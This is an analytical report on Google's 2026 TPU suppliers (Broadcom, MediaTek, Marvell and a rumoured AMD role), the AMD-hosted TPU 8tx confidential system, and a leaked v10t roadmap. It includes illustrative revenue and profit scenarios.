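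By 24 September Kerwin was more confident about Broadcom. Over the summer, there had been reports that MediaTek had won the higher-volume of two future TPU lines, which would leave Broadcom with a minority of Google's business. In Bebel's *Can Investors Trust Broadcom's Bullish 2028 Guidance?* (2026), an excerpt from a Morningstar podcast, Kerwin says this has "been debunked", because Broadcom said on its September earnings call, with Google's approval, that it was making the high-volume, high-complexity chip. Google's approval makes this better evidence than a supplier's usual statements about its own prospects. But Broadcom could still be the largest partner without a majority of the orders, for example with 45% against 35% for MediaTek and 20% for Marvell.

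Kerwin also thinks big customers will order several custom chips for different uses rather than one for everything, which would create more work for design partners. Asked about Broadcom's competitors, Kerwin named Marvell, MediaTek and some smaller Taiwanese design firms, according to Bebel's *Could MediaTek Threaten Broadcom's Lead in AI Chips?* (2026). Kerwin didn't mention AMD, even though the rumour was then more than a month old.

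Several of these commentators reassure Broadcom's shareholders by pointing to its agreement with Google "through 2031", but that date seems to apply only to networking and other rack parts.

### Testing the readings against the figures

Broadcom reported on 2 September that its AI chip revenue for the quarter was $16.7 billion, up 221% from about $5.2 billion a year earlier. That was 56% of the company's total revenue, which was $29.6 billion according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026).

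These figures can't show whether Broadcom is losing future orders to new partners, because customers order such chips long before they receive them. The quarter also ended on 2 August, only four days after Marvell signed its agreement and before the AMD rumour appeared.

Broadcom's forecast is a better test. Some analysts on the September call thought it was conservative, according to Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Chief executive Hock Tan replied that Broadcom "can ship significantly more", but that supplies were uncertain and customers might not have data centres ready for the chips. If so, competitors weren't what was holding Broadcom back. But Tan was talking about all of Broadcom's customers, and fast growth at OpenAI and Anthropic could hide a smaller share at Google. (Some of the chips that Broadcom supplies to Anthropic are TPUs, so even that business depends partly on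 Google's plans.)

Whether a smaller share hurts Broadcom depends on how fast Google's spending grows. Suppose Broadcom's share of that spending falls from 80% to 50%:

| Growth in Google's spending | Change in Broadcom's TPU revenue |
|---|---|
| None | Down 37.5% |
| 20% | Down 25% |
| 60% | No change |
| 100% | Up 25% |
| 200% | Up 87.5% |

The optimists and pessimists could agree about Broadcom's share and still disagree about its revenue. Kerwin expects AI spending to keep growing through 2030 and thinks investors' doubts about that growth may matter more to Broadcom's share price than their worries about MediaTek. A slowdown in AI spending after several new partners had joined would hurt Broadcom much more than either development alone.

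The most recent figures are less favourable to Broadcom. On 20 November, Kuo reported that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of the Broadcom-designed 8i series by about 1 million chips, or 20%, according to Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026). That implies a fall from about 5 million to about 4 million. Most of the cut fell on the 8i Max, the more expensive version. Google was also expected to take more 8t chips from MediaTek, but hadn't settled the details.

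If Kuo is right, some business moved from Broadcom to MediaTek, but Marvell and AMD played no part in the shift. Kuo linked it to tight supplies and to Google's policy of allocating computing power first to the development of its most advanced models. When each partner makes a different kind of TPU, a change in Google's needs can reduce one partner's orders by a fifth, even if its chip is good and its price is fair. Broadcom's next results are due on 9 December.

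### MediaTek and the tenth generation

On 26 August, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES published *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026). Liu described the tenth-generation TPU as a programme with several suppliers in which MediaTek would do more, in contrast to the idea of AMD as a threat to MediaTek. Liu also noted that people in the industry were debating whether Broadcom and MediaTek would lose orders as Google added partners.

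Several companies can supply a TPU generation by each making their own version, as Broadcom and MediaTek do in the eighth, or by contributing parts to the same chip. AMD would compete with MediaTek if it made its own version of the tenth generation. But if AMD supplied a CPU die for a package that MediaTek put together, MediaTek would gain the work of fitting the extra die into the package, testing it and arranging its delivery.

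The second arrangement would be a natural extension of MediaTek's current work, because MediaTek already coordinates parts from other companies and is reportedly preparing a TPU package with a CPU die for Triggerfish. It is also easier to reconcile with Liu's account than AMD replacing MediaTek. But it is an inference about how the two reports might fit together.

Marvell could also take on a product that suits neither Broadcom nor MediaTek. Futurum mentions Frozen v2, a reported Google chip that would build the structure of a Gemini model into its circuits but still allow the model's weights to be changed. Google's engineers reportedly expect it to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs. Google would start making the chip in 2028, in smaller numbers than its TPUs. Futurum thinks such a small, experimental project would suit Marvell better than Broadcom,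 but nobody has reported that Marvell has the job.

### What AMD might earn

No terms of any AMD deal are known, so an estimate of AMD's earnings has to start from invented prices. It is still useful to see how much depends on AMD's role. Suppose Google buys 1 million hybrid TPUs a year, the low end of Kuo's estimate for total Triggerfish orders. As in the earlier examples, each costs $10,000 to make, including $4,000 for memory. AMD could then have one of these roles:

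- **Licensing CPU cores.** AMD provides the design and receives $25 per TPU. It manufactures nothing, so almost all of this is gross profit.
- **Supplying a CPU die.** AMD sells Google finished silicon for $500 per TPU, which costs AMD $250 to make.
- **Delivering the whole chip.** AMD charges $10,000 for everything except the memory, which costs it $6,000. If it also buys the memory, it adds 20% to the cost and charges another $4,800.

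| AMD's role | Revenue per year | Gross profit per year | Revenue compared with AMD's 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing CPU cores | $25 million | About $25 million | 0.1% |
| Supplying a CPU die | $500 million | $250 million | 1.4% |
| Whole chip, Google buys the memory | $10 billion | $4 billion | 29% |
| Whole chip, AMD buys the memory | $14.8 billion | $4.8 billion | 43% |

Revenue in the last row is almost 600 times that in the first. Different prices would change the amounts, but the gap would still be very large. A role like MediaTek's, at the earlier estimate of $5,000 per chip, would bring in $5 billion.

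Gross profit leaves out the cost of engineering. Designing a whole chip might cost AMD several hundred million dollars before it sold any, unless Google paid part of that in advance. A licence would need far less work, and so would an existing CPU die, which AMD could adapt as it did for the MI300A.

The profit on a CPU die also depends on what else AMD could do with the silicon. If AMD could sell the same die in an EPYC server processor for $600, selling it to Google for $500 would cost AMD money while factory capacity was short. Google would have to match the $600 price or help AMD get capacity it wouldn't otherwise have. A hybrid TPU might also replace some EPYC processors that AMD would have sold Google as separate hosts, like those for TPU 8tx.

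### A partner that sells rival chips

Google's existing design partners also work for its competitors. Broadcom's customers include OpenAI, and Futurum notes that Marvell works on Amazon's and Microsoft's AI chips. AMD would differ from these partners because it sells AI accelerators under its own name, including to some TPU customers. OpenAI and Meta have both agreed to buy AMD's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis says both also use TPUs.

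The competition became more direct in 2026. Hart reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded its first revenue from selling TPUs outright in the second quarter, after years of only renting them out. Google was still splitting a limited supply between its own needs and outside customers, so a shortage could send some buyers to AMD.

Google would have reason to worry about how much AMD learned. Even a company that only supplied a CPU die would need to know the package's size, power supply and production schedule, and roughly how many chips Google planned to make. AMD could use that information to time and price its own GPUs. Contracts and separate engineering teams can limit this risk, but executives who had seen Google's schedule would still know it when planning AMD's products. If TSMC were short of capacity, AMD would also have to choose between making its own GPUs and making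 parts for Google.

Google could avoid most of this by limiting AMD's role. If AMD only licensed CPU cores to Google, it would learn little about the accelerator, and another partner could manufacture the chip. If AMD supplied a CPU die, the companies would have to agree on an interface, but Google wouldn't have to show AMD how the matrix units work. Google might accept these smaller risks to get x86 cores, or to have another company to bargain with. AMD has already supplied Google with host CPUs for Trillium and TPU 8tx.

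For AMD, the danger is that it would help a competitor take GPU sales. AMD expects more than $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt of its own GPUs. A million TPUs that use 1,000 watts each would also need a gigawatt. Suppose AMD keeps half of the $10 billion as gross profit, and that each gigawatt of TPUs could do the work of a gigawatt of its GPUs. If every one of those TPUs replaced AMD's GPUs, AMD would lose $5 billion in gross profit. The payments from Google would make up for the loss only if the share of TPUs that did so stayed below a certain level:

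- 0.5% if AMD licensed the cores;
- 5% if it supplied the CPU die;
- 80% if it delivered the whole chip and Google bought the memory.

On these figures, the roles that are safest for Google pay AMD the least relative to its risk. But the calculation should include only TPUs that Google couldn't have made or sold without AMD. Google could instead use Arm cores from MediaTek or its own Axion design. If Google would build a similar chip anyway, AMD loses those GPU sales either way, and by refusing the work it would only lose the payments.

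Most of the chips that TPUs replace are probably Nvidia's. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $107.6 billion in its latest reported quarter, roughly three times AMD's total revenue for 2025. AMD might gladly help Google compete with Nvidia if it expected to lose few of its own customers. It already does something similar for OpenAI, whose first custom accelerators use AMD processors as hosts.

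A hybrid TPU could also help AMD win other custom work. AMD's managers said in 2025 that they saw opportunities between standard GPUs and fully custom chips, and Google would be a persuasive first customer for a package that combined AMD's CPU cores with another company's accelerator. AMD could then offer the design to companies that have an accelerator but no CPU.

If AMD took on a large part of the chip, it might offer Google shares, as Marvell did. Futurum credits AMD with setting the pattern for such deals in October 2025, when it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares if OpenAI deployed enough of AMD's GPUs. A similar warrant would give Google a stake in the success of AMD's GPUs, which compete with Google's own TPUs. It would also make AMD's revenue look better than it was, because Google would get back part of what it paid for the chips as cheap shares. Neither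 company would have much reason to arrange a warrant for a licence worth $25 million a year.

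## September to December 2026: later evidence about AMD and the tenth-generation TPU

AMD and Google announced a joint product that autumn, TPU 8tx, which Google introduced on 9 November. It is an eighth-generation system for confidential AI work, with host CPUs from AMD. It isn't the product described in the August report, since its CPUs are separate from the TPU and AMD didn't design the TPU.

### What Google changed to make TPU 8tx

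TPU 8tx has the same accelerator silicon as TPU 8t, which Google probably designed with MediaTek. Tom's Hardware reports that the 8tx replaces Google's Axion host CPUs with fifth-generation EPYC processors, and the 8t's three-dimensional grid with Boardfly, the low-delay network of TPU 8i. Google says the new system's delays can be as little as half those of the 8t, but EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) notes that Google gave no test conditions.

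Google is probably using standard AMD processors as hosts, although *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes them as "custom", which could suggest that AMD did some custom design. AMD's own announcement, largely reproduced in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026), calls them simply 5th Gen EPYC processors. AMD has sold that family, codenamed Turin, since October 2024.

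### How the data stays private

Companies usually encrypt data when they store it or send it over a network. But a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it, and anyone who controls the computer might then be able to read it. Confidential computing is a set of hardware protections against this. In TPU 8tx, it is supposed to prevent even Google, which owns the machines, from reading the data. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI infrastructure, said in the announcement that customers need their data to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure".

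On the CPU side, the protection relies on AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). Going by AMD's description, a request to a model would work roughly like this:

1. The customer's virtual machine starts on the EPYC host. SEV encrypts the machine's memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so the software that manages the server sees only scrambled data.
2. The system checks the identity and security settings of each TPU. Only a TPU that passes gets direct access to the protected memory.
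3. The customer's prompt arrives over the network in encrypted form. The virtual machine decrypts it to prepare it for the model, but whatever it writes to the host's memory is encrypted again.
4. The prompt and the model's weights travel from the host to the TPU in encrypted form.
5. The TPU runs the model while its hardware keeps other users and software away from the data.
6. The answer returns to the host, again encrypted on the way.

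The fifth step differs from the others because a matrix unit can't multiply encrypted numbers. AMD says the host's memory and the link are encrypted, but says only that the TPU is isolated, so the data in the TPU's HBM may be unencrypted. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* points out that Google and AMD haven't published key details of the security design.

This protection matters more now that Google lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres. Vahdat (2026) describes this change in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* and writes that TPUs have nearly 100 customers. A company that owns a valuable model might want to run it on a bank's TPUs without letting the bank's staff copy the weights. The check in the second step lets the company confirm that the hardware is what it is supposed to be before sending anything.

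### Why Google chose AMD for the hosts

Google hasn't explained why it passed over Axion. Speed is an unlikely reason, since Google Cloud credited Axion in April with removing the bottleneck in preparing data. TechRadar offers a better explanation, that Google's existing confidential services all run on x86 processors. Google's list of supported configurations includes machines with AMD's SEV and with Intel's equivalent, TDX, but none with Axion. Google's security staff have also reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. To use Axion, Google would have had to develop and test an equivalent before selling a product that depends on customers' trust.

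That explains the choice of x86 better than the choice of AMD, because Intel's processors would also have met the requirement. Google may have chosen AMD because Google had already built something similar. Google Cloud's confidential G4 machines pair SEV-enabled EPYC processors of the same generation with Nvidia GPUs. AMD also advertises x86 software compatibility as a benefit of the 8tx, although Intel could have offered that too.

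Google chose AMD's Turin processor over the newer Venice. TechRadar cites ServeTheHome's explanation that the TPU 8t connects to its host through a fifth-generation PCIe link, so it couldn't use the extra speed of Venice's sixth-generation PCIe. Turin also suited Google's schedule for testing the system in 2027.

So the first announced AMD host for an eighth-generation TPU still connects to it over the slow cable that a hybrid TPU would remove.

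### What TPU 8tx adds to the August report

TechRadar wrote on 15 November that TPU 8tx confirms neither part of the August rumour. The EPYC chips have their own sockets on the circuit board, and Google announced nothing on 9 November that involves AMD in designing an accelerator. TechRadar still thought the product made future collaboration more believable.

It does so only slightly, because AMD had already supplied host CPUs for Trillium. A second purchase of this kind only confirms that the companies work well together as buyer and supplier.

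The 8tx weakens one objection to the rumour, that Google doesn't need AMD's cores because it has Axion. Google will evidently choose AMD's CPUs over Axion when they offer something Axion lacks. For the 8tx, that was an established security system, whereas the SemiAnalysis note gave reinforcement learning (RL) as the reason for wanting CPU cores in the package. AMD's announcement also mentions RL as a use for TPU 8tx, so customers who want to run RL on private data will be able to use TPUs with x86 hosts without waiting for a hybrid chip.

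Confidential computing could be a separate reason to put AMD cores in the package, because prompts and weights would no longer have to cross a cable that someone with access to the server could tap. But the 8tx already encrypts that traffic, and Google says the whole system has almost no performance penalty. If that is true, moving the CPU would add little protection.

The 8tx is also an argument for keeping the main CPU outside the package, because Google made it by taking existing TPU silicon and changing the host and the network. According to Tom's Hardware, this modular approach can deliver specialised systems "in a matter of months rather than years". If the 8t's only CPU cores had been Arm cores inside the package, Google would have needed a new package to switch to AMD. A hybrid TPU would avoid this problem by having a few cores on the package to manage the accelerator, plus a separate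 host that Google could still replace.

AMD may not be in a hurry to replace separate hosts either. In the earlier example, AMD earned $500 for each CPU die in a TPU package. If four TPUs share one host processor, as in Trillium, their four dies would earn AMD $2,000, so AMD would earn more from the host if Google paid more than that for it. If two TPUs share a host, the threshold is $1,000. AMD's large server processors have list prices far above either figure. A hybrid would therefore be better for AMD only if Google bought it in addition to the host, if AMD earned much more than $500 per die, or if it won AMD business that would otherwise go to Axion or Intel.

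TPU 8tx wasn't generally available in November. AMD wrote that its processors were "now powering" the system, but Tom's Hardware listed it as coming soon, without prices or a shipping date. AMD didn't disclose what the arrangement is worth.

### AMD's earnings call and the OpenAI order

AMD had held its third-quarter earnings call six days earlier, on 3 November. Kovar's article and *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) report no questions or comments about designing TPUs. The questions Kovar describes were about shortages of parts, the weak PC market, and whether customers would have enough money and land for their data centres. Both are news articles, so they may leave out parts of the call.

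Even complete silence from AMD would have meant little. By 3 November, AMD must have known that its processors would be in Google's TPU 8tx. In Kovar's account, chief executive Lisa Su said only that AMD had won large orders for host processors from several of the biggest model developers and cloud providers, and named OpenAI as an example. If AMD did not mention a finished product six days before its launch, it was unlikely to volunteer information about a chip due in 2028.

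OpenAI had chosen Turin processors as the hosts for its first custom accelerators. AMD has the same role in TPU 8tx, where it supplies the CPU but not the accelerator. The orders from OpenAI and Google look like results of the talks with accelerator makers that AMD's managers had mentioned in June. According to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 구글 AI 반도체에 서버용 CPU 공급…AI 인프라 협력 확대* ("AMD supplies server CPUs for Google's AI chips"), more than ten major cloud companies and AI laboratories now use EPYC as a host, pairing it with AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs and with custom chips.

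These orders suggest a simpler explanation for the August rumour. AMD and Google were probably already working on TPU 8tx in August, since it was announced less than three months later. Someone who heard that AMD was "working with Google on a TPU" could have assumed that AMD was helping to design the chip. SemiAnalysis mentioned the tenth generation and a custom ASIC, which doesn't fit an eighth-generation host, but rumours often lose or gain details as people repeat them. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, but it requires only one project, which is known to exist.

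On the call, AMD reported data-centre revenue of $8.5 billion, up 97% from a year earlier and 64% of the company's total. Su expected server revenue to double in 2027, and said that AMD had worked with its suppliers to secure wafers, packaging and memory. With demand this strong, Google would probably have to compete with AMD's server customers for CPU dies, but that may have changed by late 2028, when a tenth-generation TPU might need them.

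### Taalas and specialised inference chips

On 6 August, eight days before the SemiAnalysis excerpt circulated, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, a Canadian company that makes specialised inference hardware. AMD has since completed the purchase. Most accelerators can run many different models, whereas Taalas was founded to rethink inference by "building the hardware around the model", according to its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, as quoted in Verdict. A chip designed this way can avoid much of the data movement in a general-purpose accelerator, but it is less useful if customers switch to a different kind of model.

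In December 2025, AMD's Matt Ramsay argued against dedicated hardware for a single phase of inference. Eight months later, AMD was buying a company whose products are more specialised than the chip he was discussing. AMD now says that inference work is becoming more specialised as the market grows.

This makes it easier to imagine AMD working on an accelerator that isn't a GPU, and it brings in engineers who have designed one. But Taalas's technology has little to do with putting CPU cores beside a TPU. It is closer to Frozen v2, the reported Google chip that would build the structure of a Gemini model into its circuits.

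AMD says it plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs and sell complete systems, not to design chips for other companies. Those systems would compete with Google's inference TPUs, which gives Google another reason to limit what AMD learns about its plans. The agreement may also have made the August rumour more convincing, because it had just drawn attention to AMD's interest in specialised AI chips.

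### The leaked roadmap for TPU v10t

The most detailed later account of the tenth generation doesn't mention AMD. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Google’s TPU v10t Roadmap Points to a 512GB HBM5 Design in 2028* (2026) described an unverified roadmap with entries for two future training chips:

| | TPU v9t | TPU v10t |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | HBM4E | 512 GB of HBM5 |
| TSMC manufacturing process | N2 | A14 |
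| Packaging | Intel's EMIB-T | Intel's EMIB-T |
| Date | None | Fourth quarter of 2028 |

The roadmap names Google and MediaTek among the companies providing design services for v10t, but describes MediaTek's role as only potential. EconoTimes suggests that MediaTek might work on the HBM's base die, the layer of circuits that sits under the stacked memory and connects it to the accelerator.

EconoTimes doesn't say who made the roadmap or where it first appeared. The list of partners weakly suggests that it is an outside analyst's table of suppliers rather than an internal Google document, because Google would hardly describe itself as a provider of design services for its own chip. The name "v10t" is little help in identifying the source, because Tom's Hardware had used it in August and anyone could have derived it from "8t".

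Some of the roadmap's details match earlier reports. Kuo had said that Triggerfish, one of the ninth-generation chips, would use HBM4E, and the press had linked EMIB-T to that generation since April. Whoever compiled the roadmap could have taken these details from the news, so the match doesn't show that the new information about v10t is right.

The date is possible but ambitious. Investors expect Humufish, the main ninth-generation chip from MediaTek, to ship from the first quarter of 2028, about 12 to 15 months after its first tape-out. If the v10t's date refers to shipments and the same interval applies, Google would have to send a first version of the design to the factory in the second half of 2027. Google would also be changing both the manufacturing process and the memory from those listed for the v9t, and a delay in either could hold up the chip. A design partner would need to be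 at work by 2026 or early 2027, so the timing of the August report is plausible.

The roadmap seems at first to support the inference by Tom's Hardware that AMD would work on a separate variant rather than the standard v10t or v10i. If Google and MediaTek are designing the v10t, AMD's contribution would more naturally go into another chip. SemiAnalysis also advertises estimates for "various v9 / v10" TPUs, which suggests that it expects several versions of the tenth generation. The packaging is also consistent with a separate variant, because SemiAnalysis had singled out AMD's experience in stacking dies, while the v10t would use Intel's method of joining them side by side.

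But none of this shows that such a variant exists. One would also expect the roadmap to omit AMD if AMD had no part in any TPU design. The omission doesn't rule AMD out of the v10t either, since the list of partners may be incomplete and a package can combine stacked dies with EMIB-T. For example, MediaTek could coordinate a package that included a CPU die from AMD.

The v10t's 512 GB of memory is about 2.4 times what the 8t has, which would be generous for a model alone. But if a variant with the same memory had CPU cores, the 64 sandboxes in the earlier coding example would fill its HBM, leaving no room for the model's weights.
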